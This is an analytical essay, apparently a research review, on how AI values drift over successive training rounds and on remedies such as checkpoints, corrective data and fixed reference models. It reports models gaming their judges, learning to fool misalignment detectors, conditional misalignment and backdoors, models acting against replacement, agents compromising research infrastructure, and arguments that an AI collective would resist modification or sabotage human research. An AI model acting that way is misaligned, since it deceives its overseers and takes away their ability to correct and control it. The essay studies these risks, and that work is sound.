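Evidence on real judges is mixed, but a judge can inherit leanings from the model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to score answers. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as "achievement", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "affection". Training on more preference data narrowed the gap, but in some reward models it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. A judge built on a hasty successor could likewise keep some of that haste.

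But a change in how a model writes doesn't necessarily change which writing it prefers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. Training made one family's stories 24 to 25% less surprising to an outside model, and the other's 7 to 9%. Yet when the models judged pairs of stories, no model's preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and the order in which they were presented.

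Models also do not always favour their own work. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own outputs, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral. A judge that changes may even improve. In *J-Zero* (2026), a system that retrains its judge along with the model, the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.61% to 93.95%.

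De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, came closer to testing a drifting standard for values. They had a small Gemma model argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels and judge its own arguments in pairs. The arguments it preferred earned a higher reward, and since the same model was being trained, the judge changed at every step. After training, the new judge agreed with people about as often as the old one (82.2%, compared with 82.4%) on pairs of human-written arguments that both could decide. But it failed to reach a consistent verdict on 47.3% of all pairs, up from 33.5%, mainly because its choice depended on the order of the arguments.

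The model's own moral verdicts became firmer but not better. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%, while its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A collective that treated firmness as a sign of good judgment would have considered the training a success. No run used a fixed judge, so the experiment can't show whether self-judgment caused either change.

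### A fixed judge can fail as well

Even if the judge stays fixed, the model can learn to satisfy it without doing better work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small Qwen models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without a solution key, and train on those judgments. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

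To test whether the judge had become more lenient, Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 89% of these wrong answers, compared with 65% of those from before training, so most of the effect came from more convincing mistakes. Other models also accepted these mistakes. Even a panel of three judges from different model families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 55% of the wrong answers.

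The problem was much smaller when the models were usually right. Zhou proved that the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. The main experiments suppressed the models' reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the models could reason step by step, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut its acceptance of wrong answers to just 1.2%. When the judge used in training solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, its acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero in the check. This works for arithmetic because the judge usually gets the right answer by itself. But if the question is whether an agent should have asked permission, a judge that has drifted would commit to the drifted answer.

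A developer therefore has reasons both to update the judge and to keep it fixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating it, because a fixed judge becomes unreliable as the model produces outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. But it warns that a model and its judge can converge on a new way of cheating that is harder to detect. The toy simulation in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* shows how this could look from inside a loop. The model's outputs lost nearly all their variety by the third round, yet the judge's reward kept rising after real quality had mostly stopped improving.

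### Does disorder favour misalignment?

In the examples so far, a judge or a reward shifted the model's values, even if by accident. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) examines a more pessimistic idea, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers select for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests.

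The argument is based on an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room loses its heat because heat can spread through the room in far more ways than it can stay in the pot. Aligned models are also rare among all possible models, so random changes to a model's weights or memory should tend to lead away from alignment. Developers can correct the models that fail a test, much as a burner keeps the pot warm. But misaligned models that pass stay in the population and accumulate. In terms of the breeder's equation, the tests' agreement with real alignment falls because they have already removed the cases they can detect.

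Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. A misaligned model that still passes every test is also a rare arrangement, so disorder alone gives no reason to expect one. The hypothesis needs three further assumptions. Among models that perform equally well, there must be far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. Training must be able to move from one group to the other without passing through models that perform worse. And long training must tend to end in the larger group, wherever it starts. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these assumptions.

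In the first of two toy models, each of 10,000 agents had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and some could hide their misalignment. Agents that drifted quickly were mostly caught and replaced, so the population came to consist of slow drifters. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. This is reassuring only if slow drifters are common at the start. When they were rare, hidden misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

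The second toy model used gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Each time a detector found misalignment, training made the model a little more aligned and also a little better at fooling the detector. Eventually the detector reported perfect alignment regardless of how aligned the model was. But if fooling the detector also made the model worse at its job, alignment no longer fell to zero. A good detector would therefore rely on something the model needs to do its job.

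Evidence from real models gives the hypothesis little support. Clymer and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. They also trained two models on ordinary instruction-following data and tested them with dilemmas, such as whether to mislead legislators about off-switches for AI. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers call these results inconclusive and guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice, though they think it could fit more capable systems better.

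A reader of the essay objected that damage to a model's later training would probably push the model back towards how it behaved before that training, which might be bad but would be incoherent. They added that if rewarding finished tasks produces bad behaviour, the cause is a badly chosen reward, and calling it "drift" is misleading. The second point fits the coding company well, since its agents become hasty because the filter favours speed.

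A weaker form of the entropy argument still holds despite these objections. A model that asks permission 99% of the time has far more room to get worse than to get better, so random changes will lower that figure on average unless something pushes it back up. The result would be an agent that sometimes fails to ask, rather than one with a hidden goal, and a fixed test could detect those failures.

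## Whether a trained-in change can be undone

Suppose the coding company finds after ten rounds of training that its latest model skips checks even when the folder of notes is empty. The company could delete the notes, reload a checkpoint (a saved copy of earlier weights), train the model to be careful again, or try to remove only this habit.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs | What may remain |
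|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the memory | The current weights' behaviour without notes | Any useful lessons in the notes | Everything already in the weights |
| Reloading a checkpoint | The earlier model, exactly | Every skill learned since | The earlier model's own faults |
| Corrective training | Good behaviour on prompts like those in the training | A short training run and thorough tests | A tendency that certain prompts or later training can revive |
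| Removing one trait | Everything except the trait, if it works | Finding the trait, and perhaps some skill | Related traits, or the trait itself in a weaker form |

Deleting the memory is a complete reset only if the weights have stayed frozen. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source of a problem may not remove its downstream effects. Deleting the memory is still a sensible first step, because notes can strengthen a habit already in the weights.

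### Why going back gets more expensive

Storing checkpoints is cheap, since 100 versions of a 200-gigabyte model fit on a few hard disks. Loading a checkpoint restores the earlier model, even if no one understands what went wrong.

The main drawback of reloading an earlier model is losing the skills added since. Suppose each round teaches the model 20 new kinds of job, and it picks up a habit of skipping checks in round 2. If the company notices after round 3, it can reload the model from round 1, which can do 40 fewer kinds of job. If it notices after round 10, the difference is 180. The habit may be no more harmful by then, but the company has a much stronger reason to put up with it.

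Nor can the company simply subtract the habit from the new weights. After n rounds, the weights are

W_n = W_0 + (s_1 + h_1) + (s_2 + h_2) + … + (s_n + h_n),

where s_i is the part of round i's change that carries new skills and h_i the part that carries the habit. From its checkpoints, the company can calculate each sum s_i + h_i, but not h_i alone. Even this is optimistic, because one change to a weight can serve both a skill and the habit.

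The company could instead reload the model from round 1 and teach it the 180 jobs again. It could use the transcripts from later rounds, but agents with the habit wrote them, and even carefully filtered transcripts can pass a habit on. New attempts by the old model would give cleaner data, but slowly, since it can't yet do many of the jobs. If the company had put each round's learning into separate add-on weights, as Xu and colleagues advise, it could switch off round 2 alone. The add-ons from later rounds might still carry the habit, because they were also trained on hasty agents' transcripts.

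### A small dose of good data

Corrective training keeps the new skills and can work surprisingly fast. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which also made it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They tested it with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

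The recovery was incomplete in a wider set of tests, where every kind of bad behaviour became rarer but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original field reverse the bad training more effectively, while good data from other fields mainly stop it from spreading to other subjects. The company's corrective examples should therefore show agents asking before they delete files or change bank details, since examples of general politeness might leave the habit in place at work.

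The researchers caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. A habit built up over ten rounds of varied work, alongside useful skills, could well be harder to undo than one produced by a single short training run.

### Gone or only hidden

A model can pass the usual tests after such a correction and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added a system prompt telling it to format its answer as Python code, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

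The researchers trained three models this way, so 0.41% is roughly ten answers in 2,400. The correction removed most of the problem, even with the coding prompt. But at that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 risky decisions a week would still get about four wrong.

Mixing good and bad data in one training set concealed far more misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% chat answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well towards a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

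Gong and colleagues cite older work which found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, can survive later safety training. The experimenters in those studies planted the backdoors on purpose, but the fish recipes show that ordinary mixing can create a trigger that nobody chose.

Mixing careful transcripts in with the hasty ones would be a poor correction. The company would do better to train the successor on careful transcripts after the hasty ones, then test it on tasks that closely resemble the old work.

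### The pull of earlier training

Corrections may work so quickly partly because models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move away from it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) used copies of a model saved during fine-tuning, and compared training a copy towards the next stage with training it back towards the previous one. The training loss was lower going back, for every model and dataset tested.

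A model may return to behaviour that its developer doesn't want. On this account, models revert because of pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that this text is orders of magnitude larger than the data used for alignment, and that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Good values added after pretraining may therefore be as easy to lose as a bad habit learned later. A collective that pretrained new models on its own transcripts would also change the behaviour its successors revert to.

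In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small models on misaligned answers for various lengths of time, then on harmless ones. Misalignment fell back to its original level within a few steps, however long the first stage had lasted. Models they had trained to be safe also lost that safety quickly when later training pushed in the opposite direction.

Their theory describes this as a rebound force. In its simplest form, the force on the probability p of a good answer is

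F = −p Σ g_i² + (1 − p) Σ b_j².

Here g_i is the probability of each good answer, given that the answer is good, and b_j is the same for bad answers. Suppose there are four equally likely good answers and four equally likely bad ones, so that both sums are 0.25. The force is −0.2 when p is 0.9 and +0.2 when p is 0.1, so it pushes p away from both extremes. If the model instead always gives its good answer in the same words, the first sum is 1, and the force at p = 0.9 is −0.875.

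Models that had learned safe answers from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models that had learned from varied ones, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. This fits the theory, although the researchers could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. A successor that has learned to ask permission with one stock phrase might likewise drop the habit sooner than one that has seen many ways of asking.

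In a third stage, Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and trained them on the first data again. The longer the original exposure had been, the faster the old behaviour came back. Two models can therefore score the same on a test and still respond quite differently to the same later training. The models were small and the training runs short, but if the result holds more widely, the company's corrected successor would relearn haste faster than a model that had never been hasty would learn it. The company's agents are probably still writing notes about impatient users, so one correction may not last.

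### Taking out one trait

OpenAI's researchers also looked for the misalignment inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after the bad training, then found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other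 way returned them almost to normal.

This kind of steering changes the model's behaviour only while it is applied. The trait stays in the weights, so it returns when anyone runs the model without steering. Steering too hard also makes the output incoherent, and a single feature accounts for only some of the bad behaviour. For example, the toxic persona made models recommend more illegal acts but did not make them less accurate about facts.

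Features may be more useful as a warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. But the OpenAI team already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and it was easy to grade.

Removing the trait permanently means editing the weights. Egan and colleagues did this for animal preferences, but their method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the work. Suppose, in a toy model, that skill equals w₁ + w₂, haste equals w₂, and training has raised w₁ from 0 to 6 and w₂ from 0 to 4. Setting w₂ back to 0 removes the haste but cuts skill from 10 to 6. The company could regain the skill by raising w₁ to 10, if it knew what each weight did.

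*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) still lists unlearning, which aims to erase particular knowledge and keep the rest, as a direction for future research on repeated training. Huang and colleagues say their theory might explain why models that have supposedly unlearned something can recover it after training on harmless data.

### Keeping the old data

A developer can also limit how much change there will be to undo by tying every round of training to something that stays the same. The theory is clearest for old data, and it comes from research on model collapse, the decline in quality when models train repeatedly on their predecessors' output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

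Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces T new answers, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from, and so on. The test error measures how far a model's predictions are from the true relationship, leaving out the noise. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is

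E_replace = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If every model trains on all the data so far, including the original examples, it is

E_accumulate = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. With ten inputs, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first factor is 10/100 = 0.1. The table gives the errors for this case. Its middle column shows the errors when the training set grows as fast as the accumulated one but the latest model generates all of it.

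| Generation | Latest data only | Growing set, all from the latest model | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the first model's error by ten, and accumulation by only 1.55. Each new batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error. The error in the middle column keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of n, so a larger training set doesn't stop the growth unless it includes the older data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an older statistical result, consistent with the second row, that an estimate based on synthetic data typically has twice the variance of one based on the real data.

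Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models that learned to write children's stories. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation. The models got steadily worse at predicting real stories when each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to that data. Image models still got slowly worse with accumulation. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* later confirmed the benefit in three more settings, including fine-tuning language models.

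According to Xie and Hu's review, later research has shown that the mix of human and synthetic data also matters. Loops that use only synthetic data are unstable, and mixed loops are safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. Sampling only a model's most likely outputs increases the risk, because rare cases disappear from the next training set. Xie and Hu recommend starting from a strong model, using human data in every round, watching how well models handle rare cases, and returning to the last stable checkpoint when they deteriorate. They also say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The theorem defines collapse differently, as error that grows without limit, so their claim need not contradict it. An error that settles 64% above its starting value is not collapse under the theorem's definition.

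All of this concerns statistical error and applies to values only by analogy. The theorem assumes random noise, which changes direction every generation and partly averages out. Value drift is most worrying when values are pushed in the same direction every generation, and accumulation protects less well against that.

Suppose new notes make each generation of agents one unit hastier than the model they run on, and each successor matches the average of its training data. The first model trains on the original data and has no deviation. If later models train only on the newest transcripts, the tenth has a deviation of nine units. If they train on everything so far, generation n adds only 1/n of a unit, and the tenth model's deviation is

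1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 1.93.

This is much better, but the deviation still grows without limit because the original data make up an ever smaller share of the total. It passes four units in generation 83. If original data instead always make up 20% of the training set and the newest transcripts the rest, the deviation never exceeds four units. A fixed share is therefore safer over a long lineage, as the result by Wei and colleagues on reference data also suggests. Xie and Hu propose a synthetic share of 10% or less for medical, legal and financial work, but cite no evidence for the figure. A 10% share would hold the deviation in this example to about 0.11 units.

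### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Another anchor works on the model's probabilities. The developer keeps a reference model and trains each successor to maximise

average reward − β × KL(successor ‖ reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When there are only two options, the best odds for the successor are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is how much more reward the first option earns.

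In the two-option example, the original model deletes a file without asking at odds of 1:9, or 10% of the time. Suppose deleting without asking earns one unit more than asking, and β is 1. The odds rise to e/9, or about 0.30, so the successor deletes without asking 23% of the time. If the original model stays the reference, the rate stays at 23% however many rounds are run. If each round instead uses the previous model as its reference, the odds are multiplied by e each time, and the rate reaches 69% after three rounds and more than 99% after ten.

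Even a fixed reference doesn't protect against a change in the reward. If the judge drifts and rewards haste twice as much, the optimal rate of haste rises from 23% to 45%. The penalty also restrains good changes as much as bad ones. If the original model used a better way of testing code 10% of the time, the same reward would raise that rate only to 23% too. As successors improve, a developer will be tempted to weaken the penalty or adopt a newer reference model, and either would allow more drift.

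A related safeguard is to start each round from the same original weights. In preference-training experiments by Roe and colleagues, this nearly always stopped traits from growing. Xie and Hu also mention a method that penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It was designed to prevent forgetting, so it would preserve careful behaviour only if someone included that behaviour among those tasks.

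### Preserved weights

Penalties, comparisons and reloading all require a saved copy of an old model. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the models' possible welfare. It also cites a safety risk, since some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic doesn't list recovery from drift as a reason, but the preserved weights could be used for that too.

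Anthropic calls preserving old models a low-cost step, but keeping them available is more expensive because the cost and complexity of running models for the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first Anthropic model to go through a full retirement process with an interview. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to retired models fail. The company hopes to make past models public again at some point.

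The commitment is a limited safeguard against drift. It covers finished models but not the checkpoints saved during training, so a change that arose between two releases could be hard to locate. It also doesn't cover training data, which a developer would need to rebuild the skills lost by reverting to an older model. And a preserved model helps only if someone is willing to restore it.

### Testing after release

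A developer has to notice a change before trying to undo it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that the usual tests at release can't detect such changes, because they treat a system as fixed. If a system keeps learning after release, copies of it can change in different ways depending on the users and tasks they encounter. Monitoring may not catch these changes either, since developers usually tune their monitors on the released version, and those monitors can miss kinds of failure that appear later.

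A developer would ideally repeat the tests after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They propose running copies through simulated histories before release to see what they could turn into, and forecasting how deployed systems will change based on their experiences. Their definition of continual learning leaves out new versions that a developer releases, but their argument applies at least as well to a line of successors. A release test would have measured how the company's first model behaved in January. The company would have to test each successor against that first model to catch the habit in round 3, when going back would mean losing only 40 kinds of job.

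## Whether an AI collective would keep a fixed reference

The coding company can test every successor against its first model because somebody there wants to and has the power to act on the result. A collective that controlled its own training could also keep every checkpoint, rerun every test and start each successor from the original weights. Whether it would do so depends on what its members want by then and which of them get to decide.

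### Reasons to stay the same

An agent with a goal has a reason to keep that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible should expect fewer of them if its future self wants something else. It should therefore resist the change, even if nobody told it to value its own stability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and counts it among the aims that help with almost any other aim. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* lists resisting modification alongside acquiring resources and improving one's own capabilities. Resisting modification is in tension with self-improvement, since improving a model usually means changing it.

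AIs could also stay the same in ways that people can't. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed specification of values without loss, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The specification could be a whole digital mind, which later agents could start up and consult.

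Storage is unlikely to be the weak point. Suppose each bit of a stored model has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, independently of the other copies, and the collective repairs all copies every year by majority vote. A 200-gigabyte model has 1.6 trillion bits. With three copies, about five bits would be wrong after each repair. With five copies, one wrong bit would survive repair about every 60,000 years, and with seven, about every 18 billion years.

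But an agent that protects its goals protects the ones it has at the time. If the collective drifts for five rounds before it takes the problem seriously, it would have the same motive to block a return to its original goals as to block further drift, which could make those five rounds of drift permanent.

The argument also assumes that the model has a definite goal to protect. The company's January model asks before it deletes files, gives in to impatient users, and writes playfully under one prompt and drily under another. It isn't obvious which of these tendencies it would treat as its values, and it could protect one while letting the others change.

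Finally, an agent can protect a goal only if it notices when the goal changes. The collective could easily run enough test cases to detect a small change, but it would still have to know which behaviour to test. If a successor had a narrower idea of who counts as a person, the tests it wrote would probably leave out the same people.

### An AI's own alignment problem

An agent might be reluctant to train a successor because doing so puts its own goals at risk. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear a more capable successor. Such a system could have almost any goal, most goals would lead it to gather power, and nobody knows how to give it the right ones reliably.

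An AI may fail to pass on its goals even if it trains its successor with the same reward that it was trained on. Suppose training rewarded AI1 for making paper clips, and AI1 trains AI2 with the same reward. If the reward counts only the clips that each AI makes itself, AI2 becomes a competitor for the same metal. If they share a single reward, AI2 can still learn different values from it. AI1 may have come to value bending metal because bending earned its reward, while AI2 might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. AI2 then makes more clips, but by AI1's values it is wasting metal that could have been bent.

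Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it has happened in experiments. Salib describes an AI that learned to play a game in which keys opened chests and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. AI1 can't avoid the problem by copying its own preference for bending into AI2, because training has spread that preference over billions of weights that AI1 can't interpret.

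Whether an AI would refrain from building a better AI depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, building the better AI, and aligning the better AI with itself. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI with the first two abilities would therefore wait for the third, and he predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if AIs had a say.

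The predicted order has held up well since 2024. AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement with aligned systems. But the waiting hasn't happened, since models help build their successors when developers ask. This is weak evidence against Salib, because present models may have no strong goals of their own to protect, and they don't decide whether the work goes ahead.

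A simple calculation shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a successor would achieve G times as much as its maker, with probability q that it keeps the maker's goals, and that it is worthless to the maker otherwise. Training it is worthwhile when

q × G > 1.

A chance of just over 10% is enough if G is 10, but it has to be at least 91% if G is 1.1. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost anything, and a large G would support this. But the formula compares training now with never training. A collective in secure control, without competitors, could spend a century raising q first and lose comparatively little. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for this collective than for an AI that still has competitors.

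The argument is harder to apply to gradual drift. A successor that keeps 99% of its maker's concerns and gets 20% more done looks like a good trade-off. If the goal is to make paper clips, the extra output may make up for the drift, even after 100 rounds. But if the goal is to keep a commitment, such as never acting without permission, extra output doesn't make up for breaking it more often. The newest agent also judges each trade-off, and its standards have already drifted.

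An agent could try to catch drift and change its goals back. Salib's reply to this suggestion was that a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. He thinks an AI might be able to predict such a change and stop just before it happened, but he doubts this would work unless the AI could rigorously monitor the relevant weights. That would require it to have solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a model's weights represent.

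Salib considers two ways an AI could gain power without new training. It could run millions of exact copies of itself or build faster hardware. Both would suit a collective that kept its weights frozen, but neither is completely safe for the AI. If its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, every copy is a competitor. An AI running many times faster than before would face different tradeoffs and opportunities, and might develop new priorities.

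### How much AI does for its successors now

AI systems already do a large and growing share of this work, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

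IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The 26% figure partly reflects Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

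OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks people give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Researchers had changed what they delegated over that period, so better models explain only part of the rise. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

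This work has probably made AI development faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

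People still make the decisions that matter most for drift. In its September report, OpenAI says people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of what its agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. When the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release.

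People already do little of the checking themselves. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and staff review roughly the 50 most urgent. AI could take over those 50 reviews with little effect on the total amount of checking. The bigger change in a collective would be that no outsider could act on the findings.

### Groups that hold back

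Even if most members wanted to keep the original values, a minority could change the collective. Suppose 90% of its computing power belongs to groups that keep their weights frozen, and 10% to groups that train successors on their accumulated experience. If training makes the second kind grow 20% faster in each round, the ratio of their computing power to the rest after n rounds is

1/9 × 1.2ⁿ.

The minority owns more than half of the total after 13 rounds, although no group has changed its policy. Its members wouldn't need to start with unusual values. It would be enough for them to care less than others about keeping their values, since agents that don't mind changing have no reason to wait.

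The majority could prevent this by cutting the minority off from electricity and chips while it still controls them. Whether groups hold back then depends on what each expects from the others. Suppose there are two groups, and each gets 10 points if both hold back and 4 if both train. If only one trains, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. A group that expects the other to hold back with probability p compares

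10p with 7p + 4(1 − p),

and should hold back if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If training alone earned 12 points instead of 7, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by training whatever the other does. Salib thinks AI development may be a stag hunt, which is somewhat easier to solve.

He also thinks AIs could coordinate better than people. They might be able to show one another their code, and an agent facing an exact copy of itself can infer something about the copy's plans from its own. In a collective that runs on one model with empty memories, p would be close to 1. But agents that have spent months reading different notes are no longer exact copies in the relevant sense. Drift in memory could therefore weaken the coordination needed to stop drift in training, so an agreement would be easiest to reach early.

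Salib is also optimistic because very few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first. A collective that had seized control might have millions of agents, though possibly only a handful of different models. On the other hand, Salib's small group of AIs has to worry that humans will keep building new models, and he suggests that the group might sabotage the humans' research. A collective in control would not have that problem.

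A rule that covers only some models may just move the training elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The people involved were following the rules, and the chips were too valuable to leave idle. If a collective froze its main model, its spare capacity might similarly go into other models that the rule didn't mention.

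The collective could also drift from the original values without anyone in it deciding to abandon them. One agent writes a note, another condenses it, a third picks transcripts that show finished work, and a fourth starts the training run on schedule. Salib observes that large systems such as corporations and governments often behave in ways that diverge from their members' goals. If routine work changes the values unless the collective deliberately decides to keep them fixed, an indifferent collective would drift.

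### Different motives for building a successor

An agent may use only some of its values when it designs a successor. People who write out a moral theory tend to omit things they care about in daily life, such as fun, because these are hard to justify formally. Similarly, if the company's agents were asked to write tests for their successor, they would cover working programs and safe handling of passwords, which are easy to specify, but might leave out their habit of telling a tired user that a change can wait until morning.

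In everyday work an aim that goes unused on Monday can still influence what the agent does on Tuesday. An omission from a successor's training affects all of its copies at once, and the successor then designs the next model without the missing aim. If each aim has a 95% chance of surviving a succession and nothing brings it back, its chance of surviving 20 successions is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

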